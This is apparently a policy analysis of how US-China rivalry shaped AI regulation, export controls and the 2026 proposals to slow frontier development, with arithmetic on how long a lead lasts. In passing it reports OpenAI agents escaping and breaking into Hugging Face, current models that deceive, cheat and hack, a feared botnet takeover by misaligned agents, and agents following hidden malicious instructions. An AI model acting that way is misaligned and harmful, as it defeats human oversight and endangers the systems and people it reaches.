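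These are serious reasons to prefer an American lead. But the premise compares a Chinese lead with the danger of moving too fast, and Chhabra doesn't estimate that danger. His main example is also a reason for stronger safeguards in the United States, since the hackers used an American model.

The comparison depends on how likely each outcome is as well as how bad it would be. Suppose a safety rule raised the chance of a lasting Chinese lead by one percentage point and lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by two. The rule would be worth having unless the Chinese lead were more than twice as bad as the catastrophe, so someone could think Chinese dominance would be terrible and still support the rule. The race models call this relative badness enmity, and it can differ between two people who agree about China because they may disagree completely about how bad a disaster would be.

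Even someone who accepts the whole argument for delaying AI rules because of the rivalry has to say how long the delay should last. If the rivalry lasts for decades, waiting for it to end means having no rules while the technology changes radically. Alexander adds that modest rules now may prevent much harsher ones later, because governments overreact after a catastrophe.

### How the argument has fared in Washington

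The argument that regulating American technology companies would help China is older than ChatGPT, and people first used it against privacy and antitrust laws. *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, collects examples from 2017 to 2023. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg said that privacy rules would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. The following year his deputy at Facebook, Sheryl Sandberg, answered calls to break up big technology companies by saying that nobody was going to break up China's. In September 2021 twelve former security officials signed a letter warning that new antitrust laws would help China, and within a week reporters had found that all twelve had ties to the big companies.

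A timeline of selected quotations can show that an argument was common, but not that it changed any votes. One of the institute's entries is also a counterexample. In July 2021 President Biden said the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home, so he used foreign rivals as a reason to regulate American companies.

AI companies have cited competition with China to seek government support as well as freedom from regulation. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its 2025 advice on the government's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to let developers train on copyrighted work. AI Now Institute's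 *AI Arms Race 2.0* (2025) describes how the race also came to justify subsidies and investment. But the same fear of China hurt part of the industry by closing a huge market to Nvidia.

In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety testing, warned on a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models, even when they weren't used for anything risky. A year later he signed a milder law on the same subject.

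President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign, months before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which came out the same day he revoked the order. David Sacks, his AI adviser, then justified the repeal by saying that R1 showed Trump was right.

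The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing regulatory barriers and discouraged states from passing their own AI laws. Earlier that month, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, despite its supporters' warnings that a patchwork of state rules would help China. Trump renewed the effort in December 2025 with an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

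Congress then moved towards a bargain in which federal rules would replace state ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Jay Obernolte, a Republican sponsor, introduced a later version in July as the FRONTIER Act. He used the race as an argument for regulation, saying that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States the global leader, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

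By December there were three serious bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who would test the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
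| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |

None of these bills would override stronger state laws, and none has passed. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In September, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the administration still says it would rather work with companies than regulate them. Even so, it has secured their promise to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's approval system would in effect make official what the administration already does.

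The rivalry with China was constant, but Washington's response changed from mandatory reporting in 2023 to deregulation in 2025 and government testing in 2026. The rivalry can't explain these changes by itself. More capable models, the escape of OpenAI's agents and a change of president must account for much of them. The argument that "China would win" seems to have worked best when it gave politicians a reason to do what they already wanted, and it failed badly in the 99 to 1 vote.

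### Export controls

The chip controls are the clearest case of rivalry changing policy, because they wouldn't exist without it. They're also the hardest to judge, since they have several conflicting effects.

US export controls slow China's AI development. Chhabra says that the best American-designed chips are about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that manufacturers make perhaps a hundred times as many. China can't legally buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. Chhabra calls these machines America's most durable leverage, because Chinese buyers can stockpile or smuggle finished chips but would find it extremely hard to make a full set of the machines.

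Chhabra argues that the controls are too weak. Chinese companies stockpiled equipment before allied governments acted, and they can rent chips or use American models through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from using its models, wherever they are based. Enforcement has also been poor. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about Nvidia chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed, and he said he hadn't known about the diversion.

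A bigger American lead could also allow more time for safety work. A leader that is a year ahead can delay a release by three months more easily than one that is a few weeks ahead. But the lead only helps if the leader uses some of it to slow down. Chhabra asked Congress to keep the lead as large as possible, and none of his four recommendations was to use part of it this way. Competition among American companies has also used up some of the American advantage, since any company that slowed down on the strength of the national lead would fall behind the others.

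The two governments' AI policies have reduced trust between them. In Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), the guest writer Edemilson Paraná calls the result something like a security dilemma, in which American restrictions make China work harder at self-reliance, and Chinese advances then persuade Washington that it needs tighter restrictions.

Chhabra and Alexander would answer that China was going to pursue self-reliance in chips anyway. They have a point, since Beijing had a national fund for chipmaking by 2014 and a plan for industrial self-sufficiency by 2015, well before the US export controls of October 2022. Chhabra thinks the Communist Party wants to make China independent of the world while keeping the world dependent on China. If so, selling China chips would not earn any goodwill. The controls probably didn't create the drive for self-reliance, but they gave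 Chinese companies a much stronger reason to buy Chinese chips that were worse than Nvidia's, and a new chip industry needs early customers more than anything else.

US export controls probably slow frontier AI development in China for several years and make an agreement between the two countries harder to reach during that time. Whether they are worthwhile depends on what the United States does with those years. If it only builds AI faster, the controls will have reduced trust and improved safety very little.

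### China's rules and its view of the race

China regulated chatbots before the United States had any comparable national law. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks and calls for developers to check that at least 90% of a model's sampled answers are acceptable. Most of the risks concern forbidden political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing, but a voluntary framework from the same year discusses losing control of AI.

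The fear of falling behind may have softened these rules. Officials published a stricter draft in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and then exempted research and any model that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public. A developer can therefore train a very powerful model without going through the tests. It's hard to say how much rivalry with America contributed, because Beijing also wanted economic growth and was ending a long crackdown on its technology companies.

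Official Chinese writing rejects talk of an AI race, at least when it is meant for foreigners. Paraná points out that American companies use such talk to ask for data centres and lighter regulation, and that it makes speed look like the only rational choice. His essay appeared in a state magazine for readers abroad, so it shows what Beijing wants them to hear. When the government tightened its own export rules a few weeks later, China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) called AI "a key battleground in global technological competition".

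China's draft rules of 16 October 2026 would ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Designs for some advanced AI chips would need a licence. Companies could still sell access to their models online, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Anything already published as open source would be exempt.

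China's commerce ministry calls the draft rules routine and says they target no country. But Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted in Global Times, says that certain countries restrict China's research while forcing it to hand over technology, and that the rules would stop those countries from "cherry-picking" Chinese advances. The draft appears to mirror American policy, except that the American controls single out China and a few other states, whereas the Chinese list applies to every buyer.

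Neither the American nor the Chinese export rules make AI models safer. The Chinese draft does not cover open-weight models, although anyone can remove their safeguards. The draft gives Beijing something to trade in future talks, and it gives American officials a new reason to think that China is preparing for a long contest.

Chinese commentators also tend to see American safety measures as moves in that contest. *美发布新版人工智能行政令* (王, 2026), an article on the Chinese military's news site, describes the tests in the American order of June 2026 as a step towards an "AI military-industrial complex" and the scheme for giving trusted partners early access as a way to export American standards. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) links Anthropic's appeal that June to its coming share sale. Neither reading is absurd. If Beijing sees a rival's precautions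 as a bid for power, unilateral caution is a much weaker signal than its American supporters hope.

Hawks in each country make hawks in the other more convincing. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, according to Transformer. Transformer also reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the US AI Action Plan's opening line on global dominance had made life very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

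### When rivalry leads to more safety work

Fear of a rival can also make governments more careful. The June 2026 order is the best example. Officials worried that frontier models could find and exploit weaknesses in power grids, banks and government networks, and a hostile state is the most obvious attacker. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes the result as a voluntary framework for frontier models. 王 adds that agencies had 60 days to design a classified test of hacking ability.

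Rivalry also limits such measures. It was part of the reason the same order included a review, but it also helped shorten that review. According to 王, an earlier version gave the government 90 days with each model. Industry figures pressed for 14 days, and the White House settled on 30, partly to keep up the pace of development for great-power competition.

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, which fit on a few hard drives, and a thief who copied them would have the whole product. California's law requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights. Alexander notes that securing a data centre against Chinese spies also helps to contain a hostile AI. He makes a similar point about chips that report their location. The US government wants them in order to stop smuggling, but inspectors could later use them to check compliance with an agreement.

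US government scientists have also tested Chinese models for safety. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's AI testing centre reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models were far more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The centre clearly had a political motive for publishing this, but the finding was still useful to anyone considering those models, and DeepSeek had a reason to fix the problem.

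Safety work motivated by rivalry covers what a foreign enemy might do, such as hacking, theft and perhaps biological weapons. It's less likely to cover the risk of a model deceiving its own developers, since no enemy is involved. It also favours secrecy. By May 2026, according to Fudan University, eight American companies had agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, where outside researchers can't examine it and foreign inspectors wouldn't be welcome.

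Zhang and Du think the United States and China can cooperate against shared dangers even if neither country slows its AI development. An AI-driven cyberattack could spread through software that both countries use, so both would gain from containing it early. But reporting a failure harms whoever reports it and may show attackers where to strike. The harm is greater between rivals, which is probably why such reporting is so rare.

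### What policy might look like without the rivalry

The European Union offers a rough comparison, since it has no military rivalry with China on the American scale. Its AI Act is a binding law that makes developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect their models from theft. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts European lawmaking in this period with the US federal government's later opposition to state laws on frontier AI.

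Europe has few frontier developers, so strict rules burden it less and fall mostly on foreign companies. When the rules did threaten European companies, some governments made arguments much like American ones. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules for general-purpose models with self-regulation, partly to protect start-ups such as Mistral. They were mainly worried about falling behind the United States. Commercial competition with an ally is evidently enough to make governments resist rules that burden their own companies. Europe is also spending heavily to catch up. The AI Now Institute lists a €20 billion plan for computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and around €110 billion in pledges announced by France.

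American states may be a better comparison. Many of the companies the federal government oversees are based in California and New York, but neither state has to defend the country against China. Both passed laws on frontier AI while the federal government was trying to stop them. This fits the idea that responsibility for national security makes a government more reluctant to regulate. But Democrats ran both states and Republicans ran the federal government, so party politics could explain the difference just as well.

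According to Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War*, private investment in American AI approached $300 billion in 2025, while federal AI contracts came to a little over $7 billion in 2026. Even if fear of China motivated all of those contracts, the government would be a small customer. It has helped in other ways, such as faster permits for data centres, but most of the investment would probably have happened anyway because investors expected to make money from it.

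Without the rivalry, American companies would presumably still have lobbied against safety rules, but they would have had one fewer good argument. Congress might have passed a testing law a year or two earlier, although it has failed for decades to pass a general privacy law, mainly for reasons other than China. The largest difference would be in China, where developers could have bought as many Nvidia chips as they could afford. The rivalry may therefore have slowed Chinese AI more than it has sped up American AI, while making both governments less willing to halt development.

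## The 2026 proposals to slow down, and how much time a lead allows

In 2026 the heads of the largest American AI companies said publicly that frontier development should slow down, but by early December they had slowed it very little. The months in between are useful for studying what keeps rivals from slowing down, because people who refused or hesitated usually explained why, citing other companies, investors, antitrust law or China.

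### Offers to slow down if others did

In June, Anthropic said it would slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but it would not go first. It argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that was missing (quoted in Stephen Downes's commentary on a later essay by Amodei). Anthropic named other companies as the obstacle, and its offer did not commit it to anything until they agreed.

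In the formal models' terms, Anthropic was describing a trust dilemma. But the offer is weak evidence that it is in one, because a company that wanted to race could safely have made the same offer if it expected nobody to accept.

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The statement says competition puts both companies and countries under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. These tools would make it possible to slow down later, but the statement didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

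Some signatories added comments. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, wrote that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. That would help if mistrust is the problem, because in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model both sides race when either one doubts the other. After July, it was hard for any company to believe that nobody at its competitors wanted restraint. But employees can't commit their employers or governments to slowing down.

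### Amodei's plan

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

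He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers now have something to study. He believes an extra year or two of this research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He defines pacing as companies taking enough time to make each model safe and outsiders confirming it, not as a halt to training.

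Each of the plan's three steps needs the consent of more parties than the one before. Anthropic could take the first step, admitting outside evaluators, on its own, and promised to do so at once. The second step, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, needs the agreement of the other companies in democratic countries and, for some forms of coordination, the government's help. The third needs China's agreement. Only the first step had a commitment from anyone, and it doesn't slow development by itself, because evaluators can report whether a company keeps to a limit only after someone has set one.

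For the last step, Amodei ranked several possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The most feasible would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have the United States and its adversaries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Unfortunately, the harder agreements would generally do more to control the pace of AI. A ban on biological weapons work would hardly slow frontier development, and testing would mostly delay releases.

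Amodei argues that each side would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compares a speed limit to the Cold War caps on missiles, which left each country with its deterrent. But AI has no known equivalent of an arsenal that is already large enough to deter, which weakens the comparison.

Leaders of the other laboratories responded within hours of the essay's publication at 10 a.m. in Washington (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier joint appeals, wrote that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also adopted the idea of embedded evaluators for OpenAI. None of the three named a speed, a date or a model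 they would delay.

Altman did make one decision that could hurt his company. He said OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This suggests he saw public shareholders as an obstacle to caution. But private investors want returns too, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from them later that month (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale. In its leaked prospectus, it described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

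### The refusal in Washington

David Sacks replied late that Saturday night, daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that the appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. He had spent the day promoting the argument that slowing down would let America's adversaries catch up.

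These two arguments are hard to reconcile, because if a slowdown would give China the lead, Sacks shouldn't have wanted the companies to start one. His dare is also a poor test of sincerity, since in a trust dilemma even a company that sincerely prefers restraint won't slow down first. The dare does have some force against weaker measures, such as a delay of a few weeks, which a company could adopt alone without falling far behind.

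President Trump rejected a slowdown within two days of the essay. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). His reason was that he didn't want to cede the American edge to China (ABC News, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also said that the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*).

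Amodei and Trump both cite China, but Amodei sees the American lead as time the country can spend on safety, while for Trump keeping the lead seems to be the goal itself. If it is, the country can't use any of the lead for safety, however large it grows.

Congress didn't overrule him. Berkowitz describes legislators begging the Speaker to keep the House in session so that they could act, but Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found Congress divided and thought significant legislation unlikely before a major incident. Voters weren't obviously the obstacle, since a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that 55% of Americans thought slowing AI development would be good.

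### Antitrust law

Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown of AI development could look like such an agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could talk about safety. Altman said his company didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on it.

On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The suit may well fail, since the four executives' praise for the essay doesn't necessarily mean they agreed to anything. It could still make company lawyers more nervous about further talks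 between the companies on slowing down.

Altman is right that companies can do a great deal without an exemption. Any company may test its models for longer, admit evaluators or delay a training run for its own reasons. The legal risk begins when it tells a competitor, "We will slow down if you do", but companies in a trust dilemma need to make exactly that kind of conditional promise.

The government could remove this obstacle without changing antitrust law. If Congress limited the pace of development, companies could slow down by obeying the statute and would need no agreement with one another. Regulators could also explain which safety talks they consider lawful. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed such guidance. Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle mainly because the federal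 government has declined to set a limit itself, citing China as the reason.

### The United Nations and the Chinese channel

World leaders met at the UN in New York the following week. On 21 September, 22 of them, from 20 countries and the European Commission, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies for mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, and asked governments to set common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

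None of these requests limits how fast anyone develops AI, and neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which can deny companies a market or a site for data centres but have little control over frontier development. *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), by the head of the Future of Life Institute, called for stronger measures, including licensing and a halt to recursive self-improvement. It proposed that every country exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. Exclusion is probably the most realistic pressure that countries without frontier developers can apply.

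The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" on 22 September, and Trump rejected any international scheme for governing AI the same day. Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council the next day and asked for international cooperation and common testing standards.

Trump was more willing to deal with China directly. Xi Jinping visited Washington that week, and the White House then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which kinds of incident the channel would cover and what notice each side would give. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital, the two governments might disagree about whether the channel covered it, and the United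 States would have a strong incentive to wait until it knew more before reporting it.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), confirms the dialogue and the channel in a few sentences. According to the White House, the two sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, but Xinhua called it AI throughout. The difference is trivial, but two governments that report different names for the technology will find it harder to agree on what counts as a dangerous training run.

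### The White House accord

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The companies also promised to work to keep their AI from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Both that report and Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describe the pact as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but a company that broke it would face no legal penalty.

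The White House accepted the evaluators in Amodei's plan, but the accord's reported terms include no limit on speed. At the same event, Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The text mentions possible future laws, so the administration kept the option of a tougher approach.

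### The November talks and the second essay

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. China's account was that AI should stay "always under human control", Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Nothing either government announced would require developers to slow down.

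By then, supporters of pacing also hadn't settled what it meant. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, points out that it is much easier to say one wants to pace the frontier than to defend any particular mechanism for doing it. He expects governments to try it soon anyway, and worries that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, is more specific. It proposes legislation built on risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit and pacing. The government could block a company from releasing a model or using it internally. The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly more capable model, during which the company couldn't use it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei chose a waiting period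 because recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Developers have used AI for years to write routine code, and no law could sensibly forbid that, but a waiting period would stop them from immediately using each new model to develop its successor.

Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the promise so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who ought to stop the car but proposes to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. He now thought that slowing to 85 was a more accurate comparison.

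There are estimates of what these measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, applied a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants a much longer slowdown. These are the median delays it predicts:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
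| Waiting period of 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Both estimates are very uncertain. They assume that the waiting period applies for as long as AI is speeding up its own development. The longer one also assumes a start in January 2027 and a wait after every small improvement. Anthropic has also delayed one large training run by six weeks. Under the same model, this delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continued. Lifland suspects that this figure is slightly too low.

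### How far ahead the United States is

In his September essay, Amodei writes that how much democracies can slow down without China is "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes". If they slow down by more than that, unrestrained Chinese projects will pull ahead. Published measurements of the lead differ by a factor of two.

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to put the best downloadable Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a gap twice as large in cybersecurity. On Epoch AI's broader index, the gap has averaged seven months since 2023.

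Part of the difference comes from what the tests measure. A developer can catch up on common benchmarks by training for the skills they reward, or by imitating a stronger model's answers, while still lagging in other skills. The cybersecurity figure is probably more relevant to concerns about an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

A gap in months also depends on how fast the leaders are improving, because it usually measures how long ago they had the score that the follower has now. If a Chinese model is 10 points behind and American models have been gaining 2 points a month, the gap is five months. If American progress speeds up to 4 points a month, the same 10 points soon count as two and a half months, although the Chinese developer is no closer. Because AI has been advancing faster since the summer, the three-month figure may describe as large a difference in ability as a longer gap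 did a year earlier.

Neither measurement covers models that companies keep to themselves. If the leading American company typically uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and its Chinese rival for one month, then a public gap of three months means a real gap of five. OpenAI finished GPT-6.1 Astra and never released it, so public scores miss at least some frontier work. The public figures can also overstate the American lead, because Raschka's figure and Epoch AI's October figure are for open-weight models, and a Chinese company may have a better model that it doesn't publish. An American official with access to company secrets and good intelligence on China might know the true gap, but the public debate relies on numbers that could easily be off by months in either direction.

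Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises a more basic problem with the ceiling. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he reasonably asks which capabilities the lead is in, how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and why the comparison leaves out manufacturing, energy and alliances. Amodei's rule treats any Chinese lead as intolerable, like a race model with the highest possible enmity. A government that thought it could tolerate being two months behind for a while could slow down for two more months.

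### The arithmetic of a lead

Let the rival's speed be 1, so that it makes one month's progress every month, and suppose the leader would normally go equally fast. If the leader slows to a fraction f of that speed, it loses 1 − f months of its lead every month. A lead of L months therefore lasts

L/(1 − f) months.

| Leader's speed | 3-month lead lasts | 6-month lead lasts | 12-month lead lasts |
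|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half speed | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 90% speed | 30 months | 60 months | 120 months |

The long times in the bottom rows are longer than the extra time the leader gains. A leader that works at half speed for six months makes three months' progress, so it reaches the next level of capability three months later than it would have at full speed. Stopping for three months causes the same delay. However the leader spreads the slowdown, the extra time it gains equals its lead.

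Amodei wants an extra year or two, but the measured leads are three to seven months. Slowing down within democracies can't provide the rest of that time unless the true lead is much longer than the published estimates, or something also slows China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, so he wants the United States to pause AI research soon, partly to show China that it is serious. He then wants it to try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If talks failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

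Such a pause would be a credible signal because the country that paused would give up some of its lead. But a three-month lead allows only three months of talks, and the negotiations that produced the 1963 test ban took about five years. China would also gain a month on its rival for every month of talks, which would give it a reason to prolong them.

For a given lead, a partial slowdown has some advantages over a stop. Researchers keep getting newer models to study, which is mainly what Amodei wants the extra time for, and companies don't have to lay off teams they will need again. But a partial slowdown is harder to define, and so harder to check. An outsider can tell when a company has stopped training, but to tell whether it is working at half speed, they would have to know how fast it could have gone.

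A prudent government would not use its whole lead. If it kept a month in reserve in case the measurements were wrong, a three-month lead would allow only a two-month pause, or four months of development at half speed.

### When the rival learns from the leader

The simple formula assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. It probably does in part, since Chinese developers learn from American models. Suppose half of the rival's progress comes from imitation and slows in proportion to the leader. With the leader at half speed, the rival's speed drops to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The gap then closes by a quarter of a month each month, so a three-month lead lasts 12 months instead of six. If all of the rival's progress came from imitation, it would slow as much as the leader and never overtake it.

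The figure of one-half is illustrative, and nobody outside the Chinese companies knows the real share. The benefit would also come late, because a rival still learning from last spring's American models wouldn't run short of material as soon as the American companies slowed down. A three-month lead could be gone before then.

Anything else that slows the rival helps in the same way. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei answers the objection about China partly by pointing out that the United States has other ways to restrain it, and that he supports three bills on chips and chipmaking tools. If such measures cut the rival's speed to 0.75, the lead would again last 12 months at half speed. They would also make the third step of Amodei's plan harder, for the same reasons that earlier export controls set back trust.

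Theft, by contrast, could erase the lead overnight. If a spy copied the weights of the best American model, the remaining months shown in the table would no longer apply. A slowdown could give companies time to improve their security, but it would be foolish to count on a lead that a rival might be able to steal.

### When AI speeds up research

Recursive self-improvement makes a lead measured in months harder to rely on. Suppose that any developer that reaches the leader's present level can use its models to double its speed. Suppose also that the leader is three months ahead and limits itself to half of today's speed, while the rival does not slow down.

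For three months the rival moves at speed 1 and the leader at 0.5, so the gap shrinks to a month and a half. By then the rival's own models are good enough to speed up its research, so it moves at speed 2 and closes the remaining gap in one more month. The lead lasts four months, compared with six under the simple formula.

The leader could aim for half the speed it could now reach. Half of 2 would at first match the rival's speed. The lead would then last six months, but the leader would be advancing as fast as it did before the slowdown. Amodei may have something like this in mind, since he writes that progress will still seem fast under his plan. Going at half speed would prevent an acceleration, but it wouldn't give safety researchers more time than they have now.

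Acceleration can also favour the leader. If the leader first uses its better models to pull further ahead, a few months of lead could become an enormous difference in capability, and it might then be able to slow down for much longer. The plan is tempting but dangerous, because the leader would have to speed through the period it most wanted to approach carefully and then actually stop.

### A lead in chips

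*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the real American advantage should be measured in computing power, not in months. It says the US has about nine times as much computing power as China, which would need years to catch up. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* also calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and says that democracies have a substantial lead in it.

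As AI does more of the research, a company with more chips can run more AI researchers. Parrack estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. On those figures, the American company could work at 53% of its full speed and still keep pace. At half speed, it would progress at 95% of its rival's speed, and a three-month lead would last five years.

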